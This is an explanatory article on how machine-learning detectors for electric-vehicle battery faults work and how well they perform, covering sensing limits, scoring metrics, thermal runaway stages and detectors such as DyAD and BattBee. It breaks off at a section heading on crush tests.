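# Safety assurance of machine-learning fault detection in electric vehicle batteries

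## What can go wrong in an electric vehicle battery, and what can a detector see?

Most electric vehicles run on lithium-ion batteries, which store a lot of energy in a small space and can catch fire if a cell fails badly. Electronics in the vehicle check the battery's voltages, current and temperatures against fixed limits. Carmakers, battery suppliers and academic groups have also been developing machine-learning detectors, which learn from recorded data how healthy and faulty batteries behave and raise an alarm when new readings look wrong. Safety assurance means showing, with evidence, that a missed fault, a false alarm or a late alarm from such a detector will not cause unacceptable harm. Much of the difficulty is that little of what happens inside a cell shows up in the readings.

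### Cells, packs and the battery management system

A cell is a single electrochemical unit with two electrodes, a thin separator that keeps them from touching, and an electrolyte that carries lithium ions between them. It delivers only a few volts, so manufacturers join many cells into a pack, often in smaller modules. Cells in series add their voltages, while cells in parallel share one voltage and add their capacities. *Public Battery Field Data* (Masse, 2026) lists 37 public collections of field data, meaning readings from batteries in ordinary use. One covers 300 Chinese cars with 96 cells each. Another covers a car in Germany with 216 cells in 108 parallel pairs, where each voltage reading is for a pair rather than a single cell.

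The battery management system (BMS) is the electronics and software in the vehicle that measure, protect and control the pack. According to *Fault Detection of Li–Ion Batteries in Electric Vehicles* (2025), the BMS's jobs include estimating the remaining charge, evening out the charge among cells (balancing), managing temperature and, in an emergency, opening the high-voltage switches that connect the pack to the car.

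A production battery management system reads only the voltage of each cell or parallel group, the current through the pack, and the temperature at a limited number of points, usually on the surface of cells or modules. Temperature is measured at so few points because a temperature sensor on every cell would require too much wiring. According to the review *On-Board Implementation of Thermal Runaway Detection in Lithium-Ion Battery Packs* (2026), voltage and current readings typically refresh every 1 to 10 milliseconds and temperature readings about once a second.

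The car transmits far fewer readings than the BMS takes. *Cross-modal topology decodes battery faults from sparse voltage snapshots* (Li, Che and colleagues, 2026) uses 16.4 million records from 99 vehicles in service, spaced ten seconds apart. Masse's catalogue includes a fleet of 514 cars with one reading every thirty seconds. At ten-second spacing, a remote server receives at most one in every thousand voltage readings the BMS takes.

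China's remote-monitoring standard, *GB/T 32960.3-2025* (2025), in force since November 2025, allows at most 30 seconds between a car's reports to the server. Around an alarm of level 3 or 4 on the standard's scale, the car must supply readings at least once a second, starting 30 seconds before the fault. After driving or charging ends, the car must keep checking battery voltages and temperatures once a second for an hour, but it only has to send one set of readings, at the end of that hour. The server therefore receives once-a-second data only after the car's own rules have detected a problem, so a server-side detector that aims to warn earlier has to work from the less frequent reports.

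### From a fault to a fire

A fault is an abnormal condition of a cell, sensor or connection that may or may not lead to harm. There is no much more precise definition common to the literature. Masse counts 957 labelled or reported faults, and each source paper defines the word differently. More than half of these faults (491) are cases of lost capacity in lead-acid batteries from solar home systems. Two of the car datasets label vehicles as abnormal but don't include what was wrong with them.

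Li and colleagues had better labels because engineers recalled cars whose logs showed faults, tested the packs and took some of them apart. They found excessive inconsistency among cells in 62 vehicles, abnormal loss of capacity in 44, abnormal self-discharge in 42 and an internal short circuit in 23. Many cars had more than one of these problems. Because the engineers selected cars with logged faults, the counts don't show how common these problems are in an ordinary fleet.

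An internal short circuit is an unintended current path inside a cell that drains the cell and can overheat it. Such a path can open when a production flaw or a blow damages the separator, or when a dendrite, a needle of metallic lithium, grows through it. *Fault Detection of Li–Ion Batteries in Electric Vehicles* describes how a mild short can become severe. At first the path has a high resistance, and the cell loses charge slightly faster than its neighbours but hardly warms, so simple limits on voltage or temperature miss the fault. The small amount of heat may degrade the separator further, which widens the path and lets more current through. A low-resistance short releases heat fast enough to start thermal runaway, in which rising temperature speeds up the reactions that produce the heat. The cell can pass 500 °C, ignite its electrolyte and heat the cells beside it until they also go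 into thermal runaway.

The chain can stop at any stage, and many faults never get near the last one. It can also start partway through. *Ensuring Battery Safety in Electric Vehicles* (ELJarray, Dai and colleagues, 2025) points out that when road debris pierces a pack, the short circuit can be severe immediately, and then there are no gradual early signs for a detector to pick up.

Fires are rare. Danish fire crews attended 62 fires in electric and hybrid cars in 2025, according to the Danish emergency management agency's *Brande i el- og hybridbiler 2025* (BRS, 2026). That is 1.0 per 10,000 such cars, against 4.0 per 10,000 for all other cars. The same factsheet gives 0.55 against 3.90 for Norway in 2025 and 0.45 against 7.50 for Sweden in 2024, but notes that those two countries leave out electric-car fires that spread to a building. The comparison is also complicated by age, since electric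 cars are much newer on average, as the International Energy Agency notes in *Are electric cars a fire risk?* (2026). The gap is narrower in Poland, where the 2024 figures in Poland Insight's *Electric Cars Catch Fire Less Often Than Gas-Powered Vehicles, Despite Persistent Myths* come to 3.7 per 10,000 for electric vehicles and 4.2 for combustion vehicles, though the electric figure is based on only 30 fires. At the Danish rate, an operator of 1,000 electric cars would expect about one fire in ten years, and that fire might not start in the battery.

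### Thermal, voltage and charge alarms

Most battery alarms rest on temperature, on the spread of cell voltages or on the state of charge.

A thermal alarm goes off when a sensor's temperature reading is too high, rises too fast or differs too much from the other readings in the pack. The sensors sit outside the cells, and the cooling system may remove the first excess heat before they detect it.

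Voltage dispersion, also called voltage inconsistency, is the spread of voltages among the cells of one pack. Cells in series carry the same current, so the voltages of healthy cells of the same age should rise and fall together. An outlier may have an internal short circuit, may have aged faster than the rest, or may just be out of balance. Deviations can be tiny. Li and colleagues followed one developing fault in which the voltage deviated by about 3 millivolts.

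State of charge (SOC) is the estimated percentage of a battery's usable charge that remains. SOC alarms report a charge that is too low or too high, that jumps, or that differs too much between cells. Sensors measure temperature and voltage, but the BMS has to calculate SOC, so the SOC column in field data contains the BMS's estimates, including their errors.

### The open-circuit voltage curve

The commonest way to estimate SOC is to count charge in and out. Xu and Zhou (2026), in *The Methods for Estimating State of Charge in Lithium-Ion Batteries*, write this as

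SOC(t) = SOC(0) − (1/C) ∫ I dt

where C is the battery's capacity and the current I is positive when the battery discharges. A small error in the current sensor, or a wrong starting value, stays in the sum, and sensor errors pile up with time. The BMS therefore needs an independent check now and then, which it takes from the open-circuit voltage: the voltage across a cell when no current flows and the cell has rested long enough to settle. Plotted against SOC, this voltage forms a curve, and a BMS that stores the curve can read a voltage and look up the charge.

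The lookup's accuracy depends on the slope of the voltage curve. *Performance Analysis of Empirical Open-Circuit Voltage Modeling in Lithium Ion Batteries, Part-2* (2023) shows an example curve that rises from about 2.8 volts when empty to 4.2 volts when full, an average of 14 millivolts per percentage point of charge. This range is typical of nickel-based cells such as nickel-cobalt-manganese (NCM). Lithium iron phosphate (LFP), the other main chemistry in electric cars, has a nearly flat curve over most of its range. *Electric Racing Kart with BLDC Drive, LiFePO4 Battery System, Traction Control* (Stockhammer, Rettenwander and Huber, 2026), a student project at an Austrian technical school, reports a slope of 0.7 to 1.8 millivolts per percentage point on the flat part of the curve, measured while charging the kart's LFP pack for the first time.

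The flatness comes from the chemistry of the positive electrode, as *The redox aspects of lithium-ion batteries* explains. In LFP, a lithium-rich solid and a lithium-poor solid coexist. Charging changes the amount of each but not their composition, so the voltage stays constant. In a nickel-based electrode, charging changes the lithium content throughout a single solid, so the voltage changes too.

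Xu and Zhou take ±5 millivolts as the error of a BMS voltage reading, so a difference of up to 10 millivolts between two readings could be measurement error alone. Ten millivolts corresponds to less than one percentage point of charge on the average NCM-type slope, but to between 6 and 14 points on the kart's plateau. An LFP cell's resting voltage also depends on whether the cell was last charging or discharging, an effect that *A physically motivated voltage hysteresis model for lithium-ion batteries* puts at up to 20 millivolts. The plateau also makes voltage-dispersion alarms less sensitive, because two LFP cells that differ by 20 percentage points of charge may differ by only 14 to 36 millivolts.

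### Fixed thresholds and learned detectors

The oldest kind of battery alarm compares a reading with a limit. *On-Board Implementation of Thermal Runaway Detection in Lithium-Ion Battery Packs* gives a common scheme for temperature, with a warning above 70 °C, a cut-off above 100 °C and a separate limit of 1 °C per second on the rate of rise. Such rules need almost no computing power, and an engineer can predict exactly what they will do. But by the time a surface sensor's reading crosses the limit, the reaction inside the cell is often already self-sustaining.

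A learned detector replaces the hand-set limit with a function fitted to past data. It is trained on large computers away from the vehicle, but can then run either in the vehicle or on a server. In the vehicle, it can use the dense readings and trigger a response at once, but it must fit on a small processor that also handles urgent jobs such as switching the pack off. A server can run larger models and compare a car's data with its own history and with data from thousands of other cars. However, the server receives only the coarse stream, and receives nothing while the car is out of mobile coverage.

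*Data-driven Thermal Anomaly Detection for Batteries using Unsupervised Shape Clustering* (2021) describes an early trial of a server-side detector on recorded fleet data. The battery maker Gotion had collected the data between 2019 and 2021, at roughly one reading every ten seconds. In one case, the detector flagged an odd temperature pattern 90 minutes before the reading crossed the fixed limit. That lead time is measured to the limit, so it doesn't show how long before an actual failure the flag would have come.

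### How to score a detector

Suppose that 20 vehicles in a fleet of 1,000 have a fault, and that a detector sorts the fleet like this:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty vehicles | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Healthy vehicles | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| All vehicles | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

The detection rate, or true positive rate, is the share of real faults that raise an alarm, here 18 of 20, or 90%. The false alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of healthy vehicles that raise one, here 49 of 980, or 5%. Precision is the share of alarms that are real faults, here 18 of 67, or 27%. Accuracy, the share of vehicles sorted correctly, is 94.9%, but it is close to useless when faults are rare, since a detector that never raised an alarm would score 98%.

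A detector's false-alarm rate depends on whether a study counts vehicles or charging snippets, which are short stretches of readings from one charging session. Many studies count snippets. If 1% of healthy snippets raise an alarm and each charge yields one snippet, a healthy car that charges 200 times a year will produce about two false alarms a year.

Detectors usually output a score, and someone has to choose the threshold at which it triggers an alarm. A lower threshold catches more faults but causes more false alarms on healthy cars. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the score separates faulty cars from healthy ones and doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty car scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. The fleet in the table contains 20 × 980 = 19,600 pairs of one faulty and one healthy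 car. If the faulty car scores higher in 18,620 of them, the AUROC is 95%. A detector that assigned scores at random would average 50%.

None of these measures includes time. Lead time is the interval between a correct alarm and the failure it warns of, and the lead time needed depends on the response to the alarm. A few tens of seconds may be enough for the BMS to reduce the load, increase cooling or isolate part of the pack, but a driver who has to book a workshop visit needs days.

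The harm a mistake does also depends on the response. If each of the 49 false alarms sends a message to a technician, the fleet loses some working hours, but if each one cuts the motor's power on a motorway, the detector becomes a hazard at the same 5% false alarm rate. Engineers therefore write a separate safety case for each use. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for that use.

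## How does a machine-learning detector turn battery data into an alarm?

Detectors that turn battery readings into a fault score differ mainly in what they learn from. Classifiers learn from examples of known faults, while anomaly detectors learn how healthy batteries behave and flag departures. Either kind can also include equations describing battery behavior.

### Classifiers trained on known faults

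A supervised classifier needs recorded snippets of battery data labelled with the correct condition, such as "healthy" or "internal short circuit". Training adjusts the classifier until its predictions match these labels as often as possible. The trained classifier gives a probability for each label when it receives new data.

Labeled examples of faults are scarce because faults are rare, and recalling and testing cars, as the engineers did for Li and colleagues, is slow. Alarms that the cars have already logged are easier to collect. The data from ten cars in *VBFDD-Agent for Electric Vehicle Battery Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (2026) include at least 19 kinds of abnormal condition, among them battery-temperature and brake-system alarms. But a classifier trained on logged alarms mostly learns to repeat warnings that the car already gives.

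Liu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Battery Fault*, instead simulated 1,000 cars, half NCM and half LFP, and gave 200 of them one of three faults: self-discharge, high internal resistance or low capacity. Their best classifier converts the cell voltages to a greyscale image and feeds it, along with 12 summary statistics, to an image-recognition network. When tested on charging data from NCM cars that were not in the training data, it recognised all 6 low-capacity cars and raised false alarms on only 2 of 99 healthy ones. However, it labelled 3 of the 10 self-discharging cars as healthy. Those misses matter because a mild internal short circuit also shows up as self-discharge.

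Detecting faults may be even harder in real cars. The generated cell voltages differ from real ones by up to 10 millivolts on average, while the developing fault that Li and colleagues followed showed a deviation of only about 3 millivolts. In the LFP half of the data, the faults are changes to a few parameters of a simulated circuit, and real faults may be more complicated. A classifier also has no label for a fault type missing from its training data, and may well classify a battery with such a fault as healthy.

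### Detectors trained on normal behaviour

Many detectors are trained only on healthy data, because such data are plentiful. The most common design is the autoencoder, which has two neural networks. An encoder compresses a snippet into a short code, and a decoder is trained to rebuild the snippet from that code. After training on healthy snippets, the pair should rebuild healthy data well and faulty data badly, so the rebuilding error can serve as the fault score. One-class detectors instead map each snippet to a point. Training pulls the healthy points towards a common centre, and the fault score is the distance from that centre. Both designs can in principle flag a fault that nobody has seen before.

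These detectors raise false alarms when a healthy battery behaves unusually, and they miss faults when a faulty battery looks normal. Yang (2025), in *A Physics-Aware Attention LSTM Autoencoder for Early Fault Diagnosis of Battery Systems*, measured how often faults are missed, using data from cars on the road. Yang set the threshold so that about 5% of healthy samples would raise an alarm. At that threshold, an autoencoder built from LSTM networks, which process a sequence step by step and carry a memory along, caught 15% of the faulty samples, while random scoring would catch 5%. Yang attributes the low detection rate to such autoencoders generalising too well, so that they rebuild early faults almost as accurately as healthy data.

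Ageing also makes faults harder to detect, because normal behaviour changes as a battery gets older. When Yang built the car's mileage into the network, the detection rate rose sharply to 41% with nearly the same false alarm rate, but the detector still missed more than half of the faulty samples.

These detectors still need some labels. Someone has to choose the threshold and the other settings, and it is hard to know whether a choice is good without testing it on confirmed faults. Pang, Adhikari and colleagues (2025) compared 15 methods in *An Open-Access Benchmark of Statistical and Machine-Learning Anomaly Detection Methods* and called incomplete labels a major bottleneck.

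### Networks constrained by a battery model

Engineers have long described batteries with equations, and a network that has to respect them has less to learn from data. Liu and colleagues used a typical example, called an equivalent-circuit model, to simulate their LFP cells:

U = OCV(SOC) + I·R₀ + I·R₁·(1 − e^(−t/τ₁)) + h

U is the voltage at the cell's terminals, and OCV(SOC) is the open-circuit voltage at the present state of charge. The current I is positive during charging. R₀ is the resistance that acts immediately, R₁ is a resistance whose effect builds up with time constant τ₁, and h is a voltage offset.

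Suppose a cell with an R₀ of 1 milliohm is charging at 50 amperes. The second term then adds 50 millivolts. If a connection works loose and R₀ doubles, the measured voltage is 50 millivolts above the model's prediction, and a detector can use that gap as its score. But ageing also increases resistance, so Yang points out that a model with fixed parameters will raise false alarms on old batteries. Re-estimating the parameters as the battery ages is difficult when the current keeps changing.

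One way to combine a network with such equations is through the loss, which training minimizes. *Physics-Enhanced Deep Learning for Proactive Thermal Runaway Forecasting in Li-Ion Batteries* (Khan, Ullah and colleagues, 2026) trains an LSTM to forecast a battery's temperature and adds a penalty for forecasts that break the equations of heat transfer. The model's inputs include mechanical stress, which a production BMS doesn't measure. *A dataset of Early fault diagnosis of electric vehicle batteries* (Xiong, 2026) describes a physics-informed network that uses the first 10 minutes of a charge to generate the next 20, paired with a one-class detector.

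### DyAD step by step

DyAD, the "dynamical autoencoder for anomaly detection", is the usual reference point for later detectors. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023) published it together with their data in *Realistic fault detection of li-ion battery via dynamical deep learning*. This autoencoder treats the battery as a system with an input and a response, as a battery model does, but it doesn't need a measured resistance or open-circuit voltage curve, which Zhang and colleagues say are very often missing in practice.

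DyAD splits each charging snippet into two parts. The input, x₀, consists of the current and the SOC. The response, x₁, consists of voltages and temperatures, such as the lowest, highest and average cell voltage and the lowest and highest temperature. The detector then works as follows:

1. The encoder takes x₀ and x₁ and produces a code z of 32 numbers, which stands for the condition of the battery.
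2. The decoder takes z and x₀ and predicts the response.
3. The mean squared error (MSE) between the predicted and the measured response is the snippet's score.
4. The detector ranks all the snippets from one vehicle by score, averages the worst ones, and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold τ.

Training minimises a loss with three parts:

l = l_recon + l_reg + l_mileage

l_recon = MSE(Decoder(z, x₀), x₁), where z = Encoder(x₀, x₁)

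l_reg = ‖z_μ‖² + tr(z_σ²) − log|z_σ²|

l_mileage = MSE(MLP(Decoder(z, x₀)), mileage)

The reconstruction loss, l_recon, is the prediction error. The encoder receives the measured response and could pass it to the decoder through the code, including any fault. The regularisation term, l_reg, discourages this. For each number in the code, the encoder produces a mean (z_μ) and a spread (z_σ), and l_reg is smallest when every mean is zero and every spread is one, so putting any information in the code increases l_reg. The last term trains a small extra network (the MLP) to predict the car's mileage, which favours codes that contain information about the battery's age. Zhang and colleagues found that both extra terms improved detection.

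The split into input and response is meant to prevent a particular kind of false alarm. The probability of a snippet is a product of two factors:

p(x₀, x₁) = p(x₀) × p(x₁ | x₀)

The first factor is how common the charging pattern is, and the second is how likely the battery's response is, given that pattern. A plain autoencoder has to rebuild the whole snippet, so a rare pattern can raise its error even if the battery is fine. For example, if a charger's current keeps dropping out, the current curve looks odd, and a healthy battery's voltage curve looks odd in the same places. DyAD takes the current as given and measures error only in the response, so the snippet can still score low.

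This protection has limits. If the current is unlike anything in the training data, the decoder may predict the response badly too. And the SOC in x₀ is only the BMS's estimate, so an error in it can make a healthy voltage look wrong.

The last step, from snippets to vehicles, deals with a problem in the labels. Engineers label a whole car as faulty, but the fault may be visible in only a few of its charging sessions. An average over all the snippets would dilute those few, while the single worst snippet might be a sensor glitch. DyAD therefore averages the worst share p of the m snippets from a car:

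vehicle error = (sum of the n largest snippet errors) / n, where n = p × m

For example, if a car has 2,000 snippets and p is 1%, the vehicle error is the mean of the 20 largest snippet errors. Zhang and colleagues tuned p and τ on the training data, and considered the costs of missed faults and inspections when they chose the detector's operating point.

### DyAD's results on 347 vehicles

Zhang and colleagues tested DyAD on over 690,000 charging snippets from 347 cars by three anonymized manufacturers. Fifty-five of the cars had a battery fault. Drivers had reported the problems, and engineers had confirmed them from signs such as lithium plating, short range, high temperature or unexpected voltage changes. The researchers removed the data recorded at or near each failure, so a detector had to find the problem days or more before the failure.

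They used five-fold validation, which splits the data into five parts and tests the detector on each part after training it on the other four. The table shows the mean AUROC and, where they reported it, the standard deviation across runs.

| Method | How it scores a battery | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| DyAD | Error in the predicted response | 88.6% ± 2.9 |
| Plain autoencoder | Error in rebuilding the whole snippet | 72.8% ± 13.4 |
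| Graph deviation network | Departure from learned relations between signals | 70.3% ± 5.5 |
| Gaussian process | Departure from a statistical model | 66.6% |
| Variation evaluation | Amount of variation in the readings | 55.6% |
| Support vector data description (SVDD) | Distance from a region of normal data | 51.5% ± 8.3 |

DyAD's score of 88.6% means that it puts a random faulty car and a random healthy car in the wrong order about once in nine times. The plain autoencoder gets the order wrong more than once in four, and the rule based on variation does little better than chance. The comparison supports modelling the response, since DyAD and the plain autoencoder are similar in most other ways, but DyAD's mileage term and scoring procedure could explain some of the difference. The plain autoencoder's results also varied a lot from run to run. With only 55 faulty cars, an even five-way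 split leaves 11 in each test set, so a few hard cases can move the score.

DyAD flagged snippets throughout the faulty cars' records, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that they could not tell how far ahead it predicts a problem. An operator who receives an alarm would not know whether to expect a failure in days or months. All of these results come from recorded data. Zhang and colleagues proposed putting the encoder at charging stations and the decoder on a server, so that drivers' raw data would not have to leave the station, but they did not report a trial on live vehicles.

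### Detectors since DyAD

Because Zhang and colleagues released their data, other groups could test new detectors on the same cars. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BatteryBERT for Realistic Battery Fault Detection Using Point-Masked Signal Modeling*, reported an AUROC of 94.5%. BatteryBERT uses a training method from language models, in which about 15% of the values in a snippet are hidden and the model learns to fill them in. This requires no fault labels. A supervised classifier then uses the model's encoding of the snippet, together with data such as mileage and cycle count, to separate faulty batteries from healthy ones. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BatteryAgent*, reached 98.6% with a much simpler input of ten hand-designed features, such as the largest temperature difference across the pack and how closely the cell voltages move together. A classifier made of decision trees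 makes the initial classification, and a language model re-examines the low-confidence cases.

These are the closest comparisons available, and both papers kept each car's snippets together in either the training or the test data, but the comparisons are not exact. The scores they list for DyAD and the other older methods are identical to those Zhang and colleagues published, which suggests that nobody reran the older methods on the new splits. BatteryBERT's classifier also scores individual snippets, and the paper describes no step that combines them into a score for the car, whereas DyAD's final score is for the whole car. The gain over DyAD is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

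*Model-constrained deep learning for online fault diagnosis in Li-ion batteries* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used a larger fleet of 515 vehicles, with 18.2 million valid data entries. Its network combines constraints from a battery model with a method for tracking systems that change in partly random ways. The network is designed to diagnose faults in real time under unpredictable working conditions, while DyAD works on charging snippets. The accompanying data release, *Model-Constrained Deep Learning for Online Fault Diagnosis in Li-ion Batteries* (2024), covers packs from three battery manufacturers and four kinds of failure: thermal runaway, electrolyte leakage, internal short circuit and excessive ageing.

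Cao and colleagues report a true positive rate more than 46.5% higher than those of other approaches at false positive rates between 0 and 0.2. Because this figure is a gain over other methods, it doesn't give the share of faults that the network catches, and it can't be compared directly with DyAD's AUROC. A false positive rate of 0.2 also means an alarm for one in five healthy cases, which is very high for a rare fault.

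SynForceNet, by Chen, Su and Zheng (2026), in *SynForceNet*, is a one-class detector. It processes windows of 60 readings, ten seconds apart, and turns each reading into a code of six numbers. Two of these form a "global" part, z_g, which training on normal data pulls towards a centre c_g. The fault score is the distance between them:

s = ‖z_g − c_g‖

The other four numbers describe short-term changes. They don't enter the score, but they affect training through extra terms in the loss. One term pushes the code to move in a consistent direction over time, following a rule from neuroscience about how connections between nerve cells strengthen. Others keep the healthy codes smoothly spread and close together. Some of the terms, which Chen and colleagues call physical constraints, borrow from physics by treating healthy data as a cloud of charge around a centre. All the terms apply to points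 in the network's code and contain no voltage curve or resistance, so SynForceNet is not constrained by a battery model in the way that Cao and colleagues' network is.

The data came from 20 cars and contained 8.6 million points, of which 3,204 (0.037%) were anomalous. SynForceNet improved on four other detectors, two autoencoders and two derived from SVDD, by an average of 7.6% in detection rate, 27.9% in precision and 23.7% in area under the curve. But Chen and colleagues tested on equal numbers of normal and anomalous points and chose the threshold that gave the best result on the test data. The precision they measured would not hold for a fleet. They also didn't compare SynForceNet with DyAD or with Cao and colleagues' network. Testing it on the 347-car dataset would be informative, since SVDD scored close to chance there.

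### What an alarm can tell an engineer

An engineer who receives an alarm will want to know which part of the pack to inspect and what to look for. DyAD can supply the predicted and measured curves, which show, for instance, that the lowest cell voltage fell below the prediction late in the charge. But its inputs are pack-wide extremes and averages, so the engineer can't tell from the curves which cell is responsible, or from the score what kind of fault to look for. Zhang and colleagues list interpretation among the unsolved problems and suggest adding quantities such as capacity and internal resistance. A technician can measure these in a workshop, which would make the explanation easier to check.

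SynForceNet has three alarm levels and can show how much the general, voltage and temperature readings each contributed to a detection. This breakdown helps an engineer decide whether to inspect the cells or the cooling first. Cao and colleagues' network gives a probability for each of its four fault types. Li and colleagues map which moments in a voltage snippet most influenced their classifier's decision.

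BatteryAgent produces the fullest explanations. It uses a method called SHAP, which divides the classifier's output among its ten features:

f(F) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ₁₀

Here φ₀ is a baseline and each other term is one feature's contribution. A language model receives the largest contributions and a table, written by experts, that links each feature to possible faults. It then writes a report with a diagnosis, a likely cause and maintenance advice. In a trial on 100 faulty and 100 healthy samples, the full system missed 1 faulty sample, not counting those it marked with an intermediate "warning". It missed 11 without the SHAP values and 27 without the experts' table.

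So the extra information helps the language model sort faulty cars from healthy ones, but the causes it gives may still be wrong. SHAP explains the classifier's output, and a feature can influence that output without being a symptom of the fault. The experts' table is also ambiguous in places. For example, it lists cell voltages that don't move together as a strong sign of an internal short circuit, of lost capacity and of general inconsistency among the cells. The 347-car dataset labels each car only as normal or abnormal, so someone would have to test the pack to check a diagnosis.

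## Can a thermal fault be detected early enough to act on?

Papers on thermal runaway use "early warning" to mean two things. One is recognising that a cell is in thermal runaway, or close to it, with seconds or minutes left. This requires a fast sensor near the cell and an automatic response. The other is finding a defective cell days or weeks ahead, while the driver can still take the car to a workshop. This requires long records and a detector that picks up very small deviations. A detector can be good at one task and useless for the other, so a claim of early warning means little without a stated lead time.

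### How a cell overheats

Thermal runaway triggered by heat starts slowly. A thin protective film on the negative electrode breaks down, and the electrode begins to react with the electrolyte, releasing heat. *Designing Nonflammable Liquid Electrolytes for Safe Li‐Ion Batteries* puts the start of this self-heating between 60 and 150 °C. The temperature then rises by only 0.02 to 0.05 °C per minute for minutes to days. The common alarm limit of 1 °C per second is at least 1,200 times that rate.

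| Stage | Approximate cell temperature | What happens | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow self-heating | From 60–110 °C | The protective film breaks down | Pressure inside the cell, swelling force and impedance; surface temperature only slowly |
| Venting | 120–130 °C in some heated LFP cells | Gas opens the cell's case | Gas and a short pressure pulse in the pack |
| Separator failure | 130–200 °C | The electrodes touch | Cell voltage falls and the inside of the cell heats suddenly |
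| Full runaway | Above 200 °C | The positive electrode releases oxygen, which reacts with the electrolyte | Surface temperature rises fast, with smoke and more gas |

The temperature boundaries between the stages of thermal runaway depend on the cell's materials. According to *A Review of Gas-Sensitive Materials for Lithium-Ion Battery Thermal Runaway Monitoring*, a polyethylene separator fails at about 135 °C, a polypropylene one at 166 °C and a ceramic one at 200 °C. The heat released rises from roughly 257 joules per gram in the slow stage to more than 2,000 in the last, according to *Materials design for thermally improved safety in lithium-ion batteries*. If a nail pierces the cell or its casing is crushed, the short circuit happens first, so the cell skips the slow stage.

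The order of the signals varies too. Koch, Birke and Kuhn (2018), in *Fast Thermal Runaway Detection for Lithium-Ion Cells in Large Scale Traction Batteries*, triggered runaway in one single-cell and two multi-cell setups. Force, gas and pressure sensors generally reacted first, then temperature sensors. Cell voltage reacted last, 20 to 44 seconds after the first signal. But *Operando monitoring of thermal runaway in commercial lithium-ion cells* reports that the voltage of a fully charged cell with internal sensors collapsed about 53 seconds before runaway. A detector that relies on one signal will therefore give less warning of some failures than of others.

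### Why pack temperatures give little warning

An early internal short circuit produces very little heat. *On-Board Implementation of Thermal Runaway Detection in Lithium-Ion Battery Packs* gives its resistance as tens to hundreds of ohms. At 3.7 volts, a 10-ohm short releases about 1.4 watts. Kang, Tu and Fang (2025), in *BattBee*, fitted a thermal model to a simulated 25 ampere-hour cell. With their value for heat loss, 1.4 watts would eventually warm the cell's surface by about 5 °C, and a 100-ohm short would warm it by half a degree. Charging the same cell at 50 amperes releases about 11 watts in its internal resistance, so ordinary use can easily hide the heat from an early short. Liquid cooling reduces the temperature rise further, and the temperature also swings when the cooling pump switches on and off.

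The heat also has to reach a sensor. The layers of a cell conduct heat poorly, which delays the temperature rise at the surface by tens of seconds to minutes, according to the on-board review. When the short circuit formed in the cell with internal sensors, the temperature inside jumped by 20 °C but the surface changed by only 6 °C. Even within one cell, temperature varies with distance from the heat source. In *Comparative Analysis of Impedance and Gas Sensor Diagnostics for LFP/Graphite Cell Failures*, a study for the US road safety regulator, Torres-Castro, Bates and colleagues (2026) heated one side of a pouch cell to 250 °C, while the far side reached only about 152 °C.

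A pack has few temperature sensors, and they can come loose as the glue ages. A loose sensor gives a normal reading whatever the cell's temperature. Electronics Cooling's *alternative battery module configuration for fast thermal runaway detection* (2026) proposes adding an aluminium sheet to the module so that heat from a failing cell quickly reaches a sensor, even when there are only a few.

Temperature is a much better signal when a camera can see the whole cell. In *Infrared Hotspot-Guided Early Warning of Lithium-Ion Battery Thermal Runaway Under Mechanical Abuse* (2026), a rule based on the temperature gradient in infrared images flagged 143 of 199 crush experiments before runaway, while a rule triggered by the voltage falling below 3.5 volts flagged 74. But the cells in a car's pack sit tightly together behind frames and insulation, where a camera cannot see them.

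### BattBee: a model of the short circuit

BattBee shows what a detector can do with voltage, current and surface temperature alone. It is a physical model with no learned component. Kang and colleagues describe the cell as an electrical circuit and add two short-circuit resistances, which are practically infinite in a healthy cell. A second circuit tracks the heat:

C_core · dT_core/dt = (T_surf − T_core)/R_core + Q

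C_surf · dT_surf/dt = (T_core − T_surf)/R_core − (T_surf − T_amb)/R_surf

T_core, T_surf and T_amb are the temperatures of the cell's core, its surface and the surroundings. C_core and C_surf are heat capacities, R_core and R_surf are resistances to heat flow, and Q is the heat from the current, the short circuit and the decomposing materials.

The detector runs the healthy version of this model alongside the real cell and keeps correcting it with the measurements. The remaining gap between measurement and prediction is the residual r. The detector adds up the residuals and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold:

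J(t) = √( ∫ η^(t−τ) ‖r(τ)‖² dτ )

The integral runs from the start of monitoring to the current time t. The factor η, set to 0.95, gives older residuals less weight, so that small modelling errors don't accumulate and cause a false alarm.

In a simulation, the short circuit began at 300 seconds and became critical at 2,623 seconds. The detector raised the alarm as soon as the short began, leaving almost 39 minutes to act. Kang and colleagues also tested the detector on experimental recordings from Sandia National Laboratories, where a machine had pressed an indenter into a 10 ampere-hour NCM pouch cell. The alarm again came right after the short circuit, but only a little over 30 seconds before the peak temperature. Runaway begins before the peak, so there was even less time to act. The detector worked with a temperature sensor at any of six places on the cell, although the sensors farther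 from the damage warmed more slowly.

The lead times differed greatly because one short circuit got worse much faster than the other. The detector reacted at once in both cases. Both shorts began abruptly, which produces a clear jump in the residual. A defect that grows over weeks may produce no such jump, and the detector's constant corrections could absorb part of the drift. Kang and colleagues warn that model errors and noise can cause false alarms, but they didn't measure how often this would happen in months of ordinary driving.

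### A warning classifier that misses four faults in ten

In *Early Warning of Power Battery Faults Based on Multi-Scale Time Window Features*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used signals that cars already record. They summarised cell voltages, pack temperatures and the complexity of the total voltage over short, medium and long time windows. The short windows are meant to catch sudden changes, and the long ones a gradual build-up of heat. The researchers then trained XGBoost on these summaries. XGBoost is a classifier that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the ones before.

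The classifier reached an AUROC of 97.1%, a precision of 75%, a recall (the share of faults detected) of 60% and an accuracy of 91%. If each test case stands for one vehicle, then for every 100 faulty vehicles, the classifier would give warnings for 60 and miss 40. It would also give warnings for about 20 healthy vehicles. An operator therefore couldn't assume that a vehicle without a warning is safe.

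The AUROC looks much better than the recall because it doesn't depend on the alarm threshold, and a lower threshold would catch some of the 40 missed vehicles. The published figures imply that about 15% of the test cases were faulty. Faults are far rarer in an ordinary fleet, so a smaller share of the alarms there would be real. None of the four figures measures lead time, which determines whether the 60 warnings would come early enough to act on.

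### Does crushing a cell stand in for a fault that develops in use?

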